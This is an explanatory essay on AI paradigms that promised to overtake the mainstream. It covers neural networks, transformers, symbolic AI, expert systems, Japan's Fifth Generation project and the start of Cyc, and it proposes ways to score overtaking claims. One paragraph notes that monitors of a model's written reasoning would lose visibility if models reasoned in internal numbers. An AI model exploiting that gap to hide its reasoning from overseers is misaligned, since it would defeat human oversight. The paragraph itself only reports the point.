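# The track record of AI approaches that promised to overtake the mainstream

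## What counts as an alternative paradigm, and how a claim to overtake is scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things people use thought for, such as translating a letter or recognising a face. Researchers have never agreed on one way to build them, but usually one approach holds most of the best benchmark results (scores on standard tests) and attracts most of the investment. That approach is the mainstream method. For more than a decade it has been deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The leading kind of neural network is now the transformer.

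An alternative paradigm changes a basic part of the mainstream method, and its supporters offer it as the successor. An overtaking claim is a public statement that the alternative will surpass the mainstream method. *Envisioning the Next AI Revolution Beyond Current Paradigms* (Gill, 2025) summarises a white paper from the Computing Community Consortium, a group that organises debate about long-range computing research. It describes how the field moved from symbolic processing to knowledge-based systems to statistical machine learning, with each approach eventually losing its place. This history leaves out the announced successors that never became mainstream, so it can't show how often overtaking claims succeed.

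### How the mainstream method works

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps. Text, an image or a sound goes in as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies its input by a grid of adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple extra step, such as turning every negative number into zero. The next layer does the same to the result. In a language model, the final numbers are probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

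The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Gradient descent improves them. Suppose the training text runs "the cat sat on the mat", and after "the cat sat on the" the network gives "mat" a probability of 1%. A formula called the loss turns that mistake into a single number, larger for worse predictions. Calculus then gives, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up a little. Each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

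$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The training program repeats this update over enormous amounts of text. Nobody writes a rule about cats or mats, and whatever the network has learned about them is stored in the weights.

A language model also needs a way for one word to affect how it processes another. Older recurrent networks took tokens one at a time and carried a summary forward. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that each summary depends on the one before it, so extra processors cannot work on all the steps at once, and training time grows with the length of the text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which dropped recurrence and relied on attention alone.

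Attention works like this. For every token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query with the key of each token it may draw on, which gives a score for each pair. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for the token is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the whole operation as

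$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ (with $d_k$ the length of a key) stops the scores from growing too large. Everything in the formula apart from the softmax and the scaling is matrix multiplication, so a chip can handle all the tokens in parallel. The price is that every token meets every other. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about a million comparisons, and one ten times longer needs about a hundred million.

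Developers went on to improve transformers largely by scaling them up, using more weights, more training text and more compute (the amount of calculation). Error fell fairly regularly as all three grew. Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, interviewed Sasha Rush, a researcher at Cornell Tech and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rush had just prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years. He concluded, rather gloomily, that nothing important had changed in the core design, and that the innovations had come in datasets, training and various extensions.

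Engineers first designed graphics processing units (GPUs) for drawing images, but GPUs are also very good at doing many simple multiplications at once. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that this kind of fit between an idea and the available machines often decides which ideas win, whatever their other merits. Chip makers have since made the fit even closer by producing specialised processors for matrix multiplication.

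### Four layers that an alternative can change

The description above has four layers, and a challenger can replace any of them.

| Layer | Mainstream method | A possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of knowledge | Weights that the network learns | Facts and rules that people write down |
| Learning | Gradient descent through the whole network | Each connection adjusts itself from the activity at its two ends |
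| Architecture | Transformer | A network that carries a fixed-size running summary and has no attention |
| Hardware | GPUs and similar chips for matrix multiplication | Chips whose circuits imitate neurons, or chips that compute with random physical noise |

Distance from the mainstream method depends on how many of these change. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) proposes replacing attention with a state-space model, which carries a running summary forward instead of consulting every earlier token. This changes the architecture, but Gu and Dao still trained a neural network end to end and ran it on GPUs, so Mamba is deep learning by any ordinary definition. A hand-written rule base is much further from the mainstream. Hooker describes symbolic AI as an effort to build a knowledge base and decision rules that copy how a person would approach a problem. Such a system has no weights, uses no gradient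 descent and has little use for a GPU.

An approach close to the mainstream method can use the same chips, software and data, and for the same reason mainstream developers can easily adopt parts of it. A more distant approach needs its own tools. The distance is not always obvious from the idea itself. Hooker discusses capsule networks, a 2017 image-recognition design that looks like a modest change of architecture. Its operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors, but performance drops sharply on GPUs, so its developers also had a hardware problem.

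The four layers also exclude some things that people call paradigms. The white paper that Gill summarised lists six candidates: neuro-symbolic, neuromorphic, embodied, multi-agent, human-centred and quantum AI. A team of transformer-based agents that divide up a job and a transformer designed to work better with people are both ways of using the mainstream method. Either might matter a great deal, but neither replaces a layer unless its developers also change what the system is made of.

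### The parts of an overtaking claim

A checkable claim has five parts: a rival, a task, a measure, a budget and a date. Vaswani and colleagues made such a claim when they introduced the transformer. They compared the model with the best existing translation systems (the rivals) on a standard set of English-to-German news sentences (the task). They scored the output by BLEU, which rates a translation by its overlap with human translations (the measure). The transformer reached 28.4, more than two points above the previous best, after 3.5 days of training on eight GPUs (the budget). The date was that of the paper, because it reported an existing result.

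A comparison that leaves out the budget can mislead badly. Gu and Dao reported that a Mamba model with about three billion weights matched transformers twice its size, including Pythia. That claim is sound for small models but does not extend to the largest ones, and their own study of how Mamba improves with size stopped at one billion weights. In *Hybrid attention*, Raschka gives a different warning about a model called Ling 2.5. Its makers reported 3.5 times the processing speed of Kimi K2, a model of similar total size, but the two differ in too many ways to credit the gain to Ling's unusual attention layers.

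Now take a vague claim: "brain-like chips will replace GPUs." "Brain-like" could mean almost anything, so say neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses. "GPUs" needs a date attached, because the rival will keep improving while the challenger catches up. The fair comparison is with the best-selling data-centre GPU at the deadline, and many promises quietly use today's. "Replace" is the worst word of the three, since it could mean doing the same work better or taking over the market. Those need separate claims:

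- By 31 December 2030, a neuromorphic chip on public sale will run a language model at no more than a tenth of the energy per token of that year's best-selling data-centre GPU. Both systems will cost the same to buy, and both will reach the same score on a named test.
- By 31 December 2032, neuromorphic chips will account for more than half of that year's worldwide spending on AI chips.

A chip could meet its performance claim and still fail to replace its rivals, for instance because it was awkward to program. Company announcements often fall somewhere between the vague and the checkable. In the headline of *Z1T* (2026), Extropic claims an energy gain of over 100 times against GPUs for "transformer-like models" on its probabilistic chips. That gives a measure and, loosely, a rival, but a scorer would still want to know which GPU, which task and how good the answers were. Extropic also plans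 to pair its chips with conventional ones, so even complete success would not amount to replacement.

### Five outcomes

Once the date arrives, a claim falls into one of five classes. The cases in the table are invented.

| Outcome | Test | Hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|
| Overtook | The alternative now holds most of the best results and most of the investment | A new network design promises to lead in translation by 2033. By then it tops most translation tests and developers have stopped building the old kind. |
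| Absorbed | The mainstream method continues, with part of the alternative inside it | A laboratory promises to replace language models with an editable table of facts. Five years on, the leading language models contain such tables. |
| Niche | The alternative leads in a limited use and nowhere else | A chip that was going to replace GPUs sells only for hearing aids, where its tiny power draw is worth paying for. |
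| Stalled | The date has passed, the claim has failed and there is no sizeable use | A logic-based translator does well on 1,000 test sentences. Its deadline passes without a result on ordinary text. |
| Open | The date lies ahead, or the evidence cannot yet settle the claim | In 2026 a company promises a better architecture by 2035 and publishes respectable early results. |

A claim with no date can never be scored "stalled", so the scorer has to set a date before looking at the results. "Stalled" describes what happened to an idea, not how good it was. If Hooker is right, some good ideas failed because they did not suit the machines of their time. Neural networks would have been scored "stalled" at more than one point in their history.

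### Defining "hybrid" and "transformer-like" before scoring

Most arguments will start over whether a new approach overtook the mainstream or was absorbed into it, because the leading systems increasingly mix old and new parts. Cooper, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures*, call hybrids the design of choice for frontier models. How true that is depends on what counts as a hybrid.

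The number of high-performing open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) that count as hybrids depends on the definition. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists the designs of eleven such models as of 22 September 2026. It calls any model that combines different mechanisms of attention or memory a hybrid, which covers nine of the eleven. Raschka uses the word for models in which most layers carry a fixed-size summary and a minority keep ordinary attention. Going by Tan and colleagues' layer descriptions, five of the eleven qualify. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2025) describes hybrids as attention combined with state-space models like Mamba. Read strictly, that excludes all eleven, because the five that fit Raschka's definition use linear attention, a related technique. Cooper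 and colleagues count linear attention as a state-space layer, which brings the number back to five.

The same eleven models therefore give a count of nine, five or zero, and the score of a claim changes with the count. In Kimi K3, one of the eleven, three of every four layers carry a running summary, so someone who counts layers might say that the alternative has overtaken attention there. But all eleven models keep some layers that retrieve individual earlier tokens, so someone who asks whether any leading model works without attention would score the alternative as absorbed. Raschka finds the ratio of layers more informative than the label, and stating that ratio in the claim would prevent much of the dispute.

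The term "Transformer-like" has the same problem, and a bet depends on it. Rush bet against Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard, on a proposition to be settled on 1 January 2027. The wording copied in *Is attention all you need?*, a page on the prediction market Manifold, requires a "Transformer-like model" to hold the "state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked tasks" in language processing. Frankle bet that one would. When Potts asked whether a diffusion model (one that builds its output by gradually removing noise) would count as something new if it consisted mostly of transformer blocks, Rush was unsure and said he would have to discuss it with Frankle. A Manifold trader asked about Jamba, which has roughly one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, and the proposition gives no way to decide. Metaculus' forecasting question *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art...*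 (2024) has the same date but omits "-like", so the bet and the question could plausibly resolve differently if a hybrid model leads in January.

One of the better rules is in Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine as capable as a person across the board). It counts a model as a transformer if attention layers, including linear attention, do most of the mixing of information between tokens. Qwen3-Next, as Raschka describes it, has 36 linear-attention layers and 12 ordinary attention layers, so it counts as a transformer. If the rule excluded linear attention, only a quarter of those layers would count and it would not qualify. Nemotron 3 Nano, which Raschka also describes, has 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers that mix tokens, so it does not qualify either way.

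Even this rule separates closely related methods. Gu and Dao describe linear attention as a simplified state-space model, yet the rule puts linear attention and Mamba in different categories. No definition will avoid this entirely, so it matters more that the two sides of a dispute choose one before they know whom it favors.

### Who depends on the answer

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do usually extend past trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A change in how developers built and trained models was therefore enough to change the trend. A change of architecture might also speed up or slow down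 progress, and a forecaster who extends a trend assumes that no such change will happen or that its effects will average out.

Some safety methods also depend on a model's design, such as those that monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. In *What Comes After Transformers?*, Lorica (2026) interviewed Zuzanna Stamirowska, chief executive of Pathway, which is working on models that reason in latent space, meaning in internal numbers instead of text. If models like that took the lead, monitors of written reasoning would have much less to read. Vaswani and colleagues also suggested that attention could make models easier to interpret, because researchers can inspect which tokens each part of the network draws on. Researchers could not do this with an architecture that lacks attention and would need other tools.

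Rush told Potts in 2022 that he expected to lose his bet, mostly because anyone training a very large model has to collect the compute and build the systems years ahead, and so avoids risky design changes. Chip makers then build the winning design into hardware, which makes alternatives even harder to explore. Hooker estimated that a next-generation chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and noted that it pays off only if its use lasts more than three years. A company that starts designing a chip at the end of 2026 therefore has to predict which architecture people will be running in 2032.

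## Neural networks, the alternative that became the mainstream

Deep learning was an alternative paradigm for most of its history. Researchers built the first learning networks in the late 1950s, gave up on them in the 1960s, took them up again in the 1980s and mostly gave up again in the 1990s. Neural networks became mainstream only after 2012. People who back an unfashionable approach today often cite this history, so readers should know what the evidence on neural networks looked like before then.

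### The perceptron, 1958 to 1969

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, developed the perceptron in 1957 with money from the US Navy. Rosenblatt (1958) explained the design in the laboratory's magazine. Each of the machine's many "association units" responds to a random set of light-sensitive points. One group of units pushes the machine towards response 1 and another towards response 0, and the machine gives the response with the stronger total signal. When the experimenter shows a square and forces response 1, the active units in the first group gain strength, and circles strengthen units in the second group when the experimenter forces response 0. A new square activates more of the units that earlier squares strengthened than of those that circles strengthened, so the machine usually classifies it correctly.

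Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 units in each group, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would be right 92% of the time on shapes it had seen and 85% on new ones, compared with 50% for guessing. He reported that simulations on an IBM computer supported the theory. He also wrote that the perceptron could, in principle, read handwriting and respond to spoken commands, and that later versions might translate speech, write abstracts of scientific papers, land aircraft and describe new environments from a space probe.

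Those forecasts included no rival approach to compare against, no measure of success and almost no dates. Rosenblatt promised a working model within about a year, but said the next stage might take "two years or ten years". Neural networks now translate speech and write abstracts, so someone could judge him right in 2026 even if they would have judged him badly wrong in 1968. The newspapers made things worse. Rosenblatt (1961) compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and quoted an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster, though he also blamed the lack of mathematical rigour in his own early reports.

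By the mid-1960s perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, mostly with disappointing results. The machines did well on very simple problems and got much worse as the problems got harder. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who worked on symbolic AI at MIT, explained part of the reason in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). A learning unit adds up its weighted inputs and responds when the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Suppose it should respond when exactly one of two points is lit. Then it needs

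$$w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad 0 \le \theta$$

where the last condition keeps it silent when neither point is lit. Add the first two and you get $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta \ge \theta$, so the unit also responds when both are lit, which is wrong.

An association unit that fires only when both points are lit can fix this small case, because the machine can give that unit a negative weight. The general problem, called parity, is to tell whether the number of lit points is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can solve it only if some association unit takes input from every point, which is impractical for all but very small pictures.

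The proof did not cover networks with extra layers of learned weights. Minsky and Papert had only an "intuitive judgment" that the extension to many layers was "sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. The theorems were correct, but readers seem to have conflated them with the guess about many layers. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told Communications of the ACM that the book never said neural networks were nonsense, although the field read it that way. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the story that the book curbed research on perceptrons and multilayer networks the "dominant narrative". The timing suggests that the book ended a programme already in trouble.

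Some of the work continued under other names. In an interview in Mitchell's *Machine Learning*, Yann LeCun says that when he looked for neural network research as a student around 1980, he found almost nothing current outside Japan. He says people who had worked on learning machines in the 1960s had relabelled their field "adaptive filters" or "statistical pattern recognition", and that adaptive filters later became essential to modems. Someone judging the perceptron in 1975 would have called it stalled as a route to thinking machines, though a close relative of its learning rule had found a niche.

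### Backpropagation and the second retreat

What the 1960s lacked was a way to train the middle layers. If a unit is either on or off, a tiny change in one of its weights usually changes nothing, so there is no slope for gradient descent to follow. Smooth units do have slopes, and backpropagation calculates all of them in one backward sweep. Let $\delta_j$ be how fast the loss rises as the total input $z_j$ to unit $j$ goes up. Then

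$$\delta_j = f'(z_j)\sum_k w_{jk}\,\delta_k$$

where $f$ turns a unit's input into its output, $f'$ is the slope of $f$, and $w_{jk}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $k$ in the next layer. The program works out $\delta$ for the final layer, uses it to get $\delta$ for the layer before, and carries on to the start. The slope for any weight is then the output of the unit it comes from times the $\delta$ of the unit it feeds.

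Several people discovered backpropagation independently. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams worked it out in 1981, tried it on one problem, got poor results and dropped it. Hinton went back to it in 1985, and their 1986 paper made it popular. LeCun took it to Bell Labs in 1988 and used it to train convolutional networks, which slide the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. These networks need far fewer weights than ordinary ones and can recognise a shape wherever it appears. Banks were using them to read cheques by the mid-1990s. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* cites an estimate that LeCun's system at one point read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States.

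Even so, most machine learning researchers had abandoned backpropagation by the late 1990s. Apart from convolutional networks, networks with several middle layers rarely produced impressive results. The formula above helps explain why. Each step back multiplies the signal by a weight and a slope, and the S-shaped units of the time had a slope of at most 0.25. Along a single path through ten layers, with weights no larger than one, the signal shrinks at least a millionfold, so the early layers learn almost nothing.

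The method that took over was the support vector machine (SVM), which sorts examples into two classes. It first expands each input into a longer list of features by a formula that never changes. Suppose one class of points sits inside a ring formed by the other. No straight line separates them, but if the list includes $x^2$ and $y^2$, a flat boundary will do, because $x^2+y^2$ is small for the inner class and large for the outer. The SVM then learns one layer of weights on those fixed features. Of all the boundaries that separate the classes, it picks the one with the widest gap (the maximum margin) between itself and the nearest examples:

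$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot\phi(x_i)+b)\ \ge\ 1$$

Here $\phi(x_i)$ is the feature list of example $i$, $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on its class, and $b$ shifts the boundary. The full gap between the classes is $2/\lVert w\rVert$, so small weights mean a wide gap. The problem has a single best solution that any competent user will find, a guarantee neural networks didn't offer. Hinton has called SVMs a clever reincarnation of the perceptron, since both put one learned layer on top of features that the machine doesn't learn.

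On the best-known test, recognizing handwritten digits, SVMs were not ahead of neural networks. In 1995, *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, compared the main methods on 10,000 digits after training them on 60,000 others.

| Method | Test error | Training time (days) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet 1, a small convolutional network | 1.7% | 3 | 0.012 |
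| Soft-margin SVM | 1.1% | 10 | 11 |
| LeNet 4 | 1.1% | 14 | 0.068 |
| LeNet 5 | 0.9% | 20 | 0.24 |
| Three copies of LeNet 4 in combination | 0.7% | 35 | 0.21 |

LeNet 5 misread 20 fewer digits per 10,000 than the SVM, a gap of 0.2 percentage points, and LeCun and colleagues put the uncertainty of each score at about 0.1 points. Their two best networks also had extra training data, artificially distorted copies of the digits. The SVM used no information about how the pixels were arranged, and would have done just as well if every image had been scrambled in the same way. LeCun and colleagues acknowledged that this made its score remarkable. But the SVM took two seconds to read a digit, about 50 times as long as LeNet 5.

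In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun argues that researchers were plainly wrong to drop neural networks for over ten years because the theory was unsatisfying, despite ample evidence that they worked. Hinton gives a kinder explanation, that SVMs worked well, needed less expertise and gave repeatable results, while deep networks mostly disappointed. The table supports LeCun on digits. Hinton is probably closer to the truth on most other problems, since attempts to use neural networks on larger and more complex images had gone badly.

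### The bet between Jackel and Vapnik

Larry Jackel ran the Bell Labs group where LeCun worked. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of SVMs, was a colleague. Both co-authored the digit comparison, and in 1995 they made two bets.

Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand, with proper theoretical conditions and bounds, why big neural networks trained by backpropagation did well on large data sets. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, on the condition that he would still win if he worked it out himself. He also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using big neural networks of that kind.

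Jackel's bet was about a real puzzle. One network in the comparison had about 123,000 weights and only 60,000 training examples, so in theory it could have memorised the examples and learned nothing general. LeCun and colleagues admitted that its low error was "somewhat of a mystery". It was still unexplained in 2000, so Jackel lost. Vapnik lost the second bet because banks and credit card companies were still using neural networks in 2005. He was nearly right about academic fashion, but he had bet that nobody would be using them, so even a small niche was enough for him to lose.

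Hinton's verdict is that both men misjudged what was holding neural networks back. The limits were practical. Computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled data sets were hundreds of times too small, and researchers started their networks with weights that were too small. Neither bet was about speed or data, or about which method would have the lowest error in ten years' time, which would have been the useful question. The comparison that both men had already co-authored did address that question, predicting that the advantage of neural networks would become more striking as training databases grew.

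### Speech, images and translation

Speech recognition switched to neural networks first. Recognisers in the 2000s cut a recording into short windows, used a statistical model called a Gaussian mixture to score each window against a list of basic sounds, and searched for the sequence of words that best fitted the scores. In 2009 Hinton's group trained a neural network for speech on Nvidia GPUs and got surprisingly good results. Hinton told about a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards.

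In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft replaced the Gaussian mixture in a speech recogniser with a deep network and kept the rest of the system. On a standard test of telephone conversations, the share of wrong words fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. Because only one component had changed, the experts on the old system could see exactly where the gain came from. The head of Microsoft's research division called work of this kind the most dramatic change in accuracy since 1979, according to Intel's *The Oral History of AI*.

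An image-recognition contest won the rest of the field over to neural networks. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, began building ImageNet in 2007, and it grew to 14 million labelled pictures. She turned part of it into a yearly competition with 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories. An entry could make five guesses per picture, and its top-5 error was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. Entries using SVMs won in 2010 with an error of about 28% and in 2011 with about 26%.

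In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered the ImageNet contest with a convolutional network, later nicknamed AlexNet. Its error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It was trained with some extra images from the full ImageNet collection, but a version without them still had an error of 16.4%. The design was close to LeCun's networks of the 1990s. The main difference was size. Understanding AI compares a 1998 LeCun network with 60,000 weights to AlexNet's 60 million. Two GPUs trained AlexNet hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could have. AlexNet also used units that passed on any positive input at full strength, so the backward signal no longer faded at every layer.

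In translation, the mainstream approach was already a neural network. Recurrent networks had taken over around 2014 to 2016, and researchers added attention to them in 2015. Anyone scoring attention at that point would have marked it "absorbed". Two years later, a single transformer model scored 28.4 BLEU on the English-to-German test. Google's recurrent system had scored 24.6 as a single model and 26.3 as an ensemble, which took about eight times as much compute to train as the transformer. On English-to-French, the transformer beat the best ensemble by only half a point, so someone who looked only at those scores could easily have missed how much had changed, but it used about a fiftieth of the compute.

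### What the winning results had in common

The margins were much larger than people in each field were used to. The winning error rate on ImageNet fell by about two percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet then cut it by more than ten. On English-to-German translation, the best system of spring 2017 beat Google's ensemble of recurrent networks by less than a tenth of a BLEU point, and the transformer then improved the record by two points.

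The incumbents had also accepted the contest beforehand, which mattered more than it should have. In late 2011 LeCun submitted a paper to the main computer vision conference about a convolutional network that labelled every pixel in a picture. It matched or beat the best existing accuracy and ran 50 times faster than its nearest competitor. All three reviewers rejected the paper. LeCun told Mitchell that they mostly couldn't believe a method they had never heard of would work so well. A machine learning conference accepted it. A result in Li's competition was much harder to dismiss, because SVM teams had entered under the same rules and lost.

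Other groups quickly reproduced the gains and added to them, which is probably the best evidence that the first results weren't flukes of one data set. LeCun jokes that the vision conference went from rejecting every neural network paper in 2012 to accepting nothing else by 2014. The winning ImageNet error dropped below 7% in 2014 and below 4% in 2015. Transformers grew from about 200 million weights in 2017 to 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, and kept improving as they grew.

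The earlier waves fail this test in different ways. Rosenblatt's perceptron was never compared with a serious rival, and it did worse on harder problems no matter how many groups worked on it. The 1995 digit comparison was fair, and the networks won, but by a margin small enough to dismiss.

### What a forecaster could have known in 1995 and 2005

A forecaster in 1995 had good reason to expect neural networks to pull ahead, at least on images. In the digit comparison, each larger LeNet did better than the last. LeCun and colleagues also noted that five years earlier LeNet 5 would have needed several months of training and more data than existed. Computers were getting faster, and data sets had grown from the 7,000 digits that LeCun thought a huge collection in 1988 to 60,000.

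The date was much harder to predict. Suppose a forecaster in 1995 had somehow known that neural networks needed computers a thousand times faster. That is ten doublings, which take 15 to 20 years at one doubling every 18 months to two years, giving a date between 2010 and 2015. This would have been very accurate, but the thousandfold figure comes from Hinton's hindsight. In 1995 the shortfall could just as well have been tenfold or a millionfold, so an honest forecast would have had to span several decades.

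By 2005 the prospects for neural networks looked worse. Convolutional networks still held the best scores on digit recognition, according to LeCun, but SVMs were very close and few researchers cared. LeCun himself had stopped working on neural networks from 1996 to 2002. Experts surveyed in 2005 would have given the networks little chance. The persistence of a few believers was weak evidence, since every failed approach has believers too. The backers of expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, had been just as sure of themselves. A sensible forecaster would have put the chance of a takeover within five years quite low, and noted that it would rise with a much larger set of labelled images and cheap chips that researchers could program to train networks.

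Both arrived within four years. Nvidia announced CUDA, the software that opened its GPUs to general calculation, in 2006, and Li's group published ImageNet in 2009. Hardly anyone took either as a sign that neural networks would succeed. Investors disliked the cost of CUDA, and the vision conference gave ImageNet a poster instead of a talk. But a forecaster with that list would have raised the odds of success by 2009, and again when the speech results came in. The second increase would have come at least a year before AlexNet, while Li was wondering whether her bet on ImageNet had failed, because SVMs had won her competition twice with little progress.

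## Symbolic AI and hand-written knowledge

Neural networks spent decades as the challenger. For much of that time, the mainstream method was symbolic AI, which relied on hand-written rules. Two of its leaders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, argued that a program with enough structured facts would eventually show broad intelligence, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Another, Minsky, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation". Symbolic AI later lost its lead. Its longest project, Cyc, began as a plan to rescue the method and became an alternative to the mainstream.

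### Three rules and a rusty car

A rule-based system needs facts, if-then rules, and an inference engine, which is a general program that works out what follows from the rules and the facts. Here is a toy system for the front desk of a clinic:

1. If X has reddish spots and a temperature above 38 °C, then X has a suspicious rash.
2. If X has a suspicious rash and no record of a measles vaccination, then X may have measles.
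3. If X may have measles, then X must wait in a separate room.

Anna arrives with reddish spots, a temperature of 39 °C and no vaccination record. The engine compares these facts with the rules. Only rule 1 has all its conditions met, so the engine adds the fact that Anna has a suspicious rash. Now rule 2 applies, and the engine adds that she may have measles. Rule 3 then applies, and the engine concludes that she must wait in a separate room. This is called forward chaining. Backward chaining starts from the question of whether Anna must wait in a separate room and works back through rules 3, 2 and 1 until it reaches facts that the receptionist can supply.

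All of the system's medical knowledge, including its knowledge of measles, is in its rules rather than its engine. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, describes this separation as a key feature of the design, since a developer can replace the medical rules with geological ones and keep the engine. The system can also list the rules it used, so a doctor who disagrees with the result can see which rule to dispute.

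Suppose someone enters data about an old car that has reddish spots, an engine running at 90 °C and no vaccination record. All three rules apply, so the system concludes that the car must wait in a separate room. Adding "X is a person" to rule 1 fixes this. But the system still isolates a hiker with insect bites and heatstroke, and it doesn't isolate a vaccinated child who has measles, because rule 2 doesn't apply to her.

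Each patch handles only a case that somebody has thought of. A receptionist doesn't need patches because she knows that cars don't catch diseases and that vaccines sometimes fail. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a paper on Cyc, describes the same problem, which researchers call brittleness, in a skin-disease program. According to the paper, the program's rules were useless outside their domain, and no other program could reuse them.

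### Expert systems

Expert systems applied this design to the knowledge of specialists in one field. DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules, MYCIN diagnosed disease, and R1, later known as XCON, chose the components for minicomputers sold by the Digital Equipment Corporation. XCON reportedly saved the company $40 million a year. Senator estimates that investment in expert systems was about $1 billion in 1985 alone. IBM, General Electric and General Motors built their own expert systems, and start-ups sold "shells", inference engines without rules.

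The slogan of the time, "in the knowledge lies the power", included no rival approach to beat, measure of success or date. Expert-system shells, which were sold without the expert knowledge, were a bad business because customers wanted finished systems. Most of the cost lay in interviewing experts and writing down what they knew, and a shell saved customers none of that work. The finished systems were expensive to maintain and couldn't learn. Some were of little use even when they worked. Diagnosis, for example, is a small part of a doctor's job, so automating it saved little time.

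IEEE Spectrum blames the crash of the late 1980s on hardware, since expert systems needed specialised machines that couldn't compete with cheap desktop computers. This hurt the makers of those machines, but it is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the boom did not return after vendors moved their shells to ordinary PCs. Senator's list of causes, with the cost of acquiring and maintaining knowledge near the top, is a more likely explanation.

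Businesses were slower than researchers to give up on expert systems. Senator counted paper titles at a conference that accepted only AI applications already in use. The word "expert" appeared in 29% of titles from 1989 to 1991 (21 of 73) and 20% from 1994 to 1996 (10 of 51). Over the same period, expert systems disappeared from the titles at the main research conference. None of the four best-known vendors survives, but database companies such as Oracle built rule processing into their products.

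The best score for expert systems is "absorbed", although ordinary business software absorbed them. Deep learning took nothing from them at that stage. If the mainstream method must be an AI method, the score would have to be "niche".

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project to overtake the American computer industry. Earlier generations of computers had made programming less tedious, and the fifth was supposed to work out what the user wanted and do it. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* describes the aim as AI operating systems that engineers would write in the language Prolog.

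A Prolog program is a set of facts and rules much like the clinic's, and running it means searching for a proof. If a conclusion depends on two independent conditions, separate processors can check them at the same time. The project therefore designed parallel machines for logical inference, changing the hardware as well as the software.

*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the project's cost as ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, and its staff as around 100 young engineers. That cost is less than half of what Senator estimates companies put into expert systems in 1985 alone, so the project's reputation as a huge gamble owes more to the alarm it caused abroad than to its budget.

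By June 1992 Japan's Fifth Generation project had missed many of its goals, and the government offered its software free to anyone, including foreigners. The New York Times, in a story that Watkins reproduces, reported that Japan's own computer industry didn't want the technology. The industry had changed direction during the project's ten years, while the project had kept to its plan. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's head, acknowledged that people were criticising it for having "failed to achieve such grand goals".

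Some foreign experts judged the project much more favorably. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised it for showing that logic could serve as one efficient framework for both machines and software, and for the large gains from parallel processing. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the most valuable part was the plan itself, because it brought experts together and built a consensus. Both could be right, but the goal was to lead the computer industry by 1992, and a good parallel Prolog machine that nobody wants to buy doesn't achieve that, so the project's score is "stalled".

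### Cyc, 1984 onwards

American companies responded to the Fifth Generation by forming a research consortium in Austin, Texas, where Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984. Lenat was known for AM, a program that started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb, rediscovered prime numbers, and then stopped finding anything interesting. He concluded that a program could keep learning only if it started with a great deal of knowledge about the world. Most of that knowledge is too obvious for anyone to have published, so people would have to type it in.

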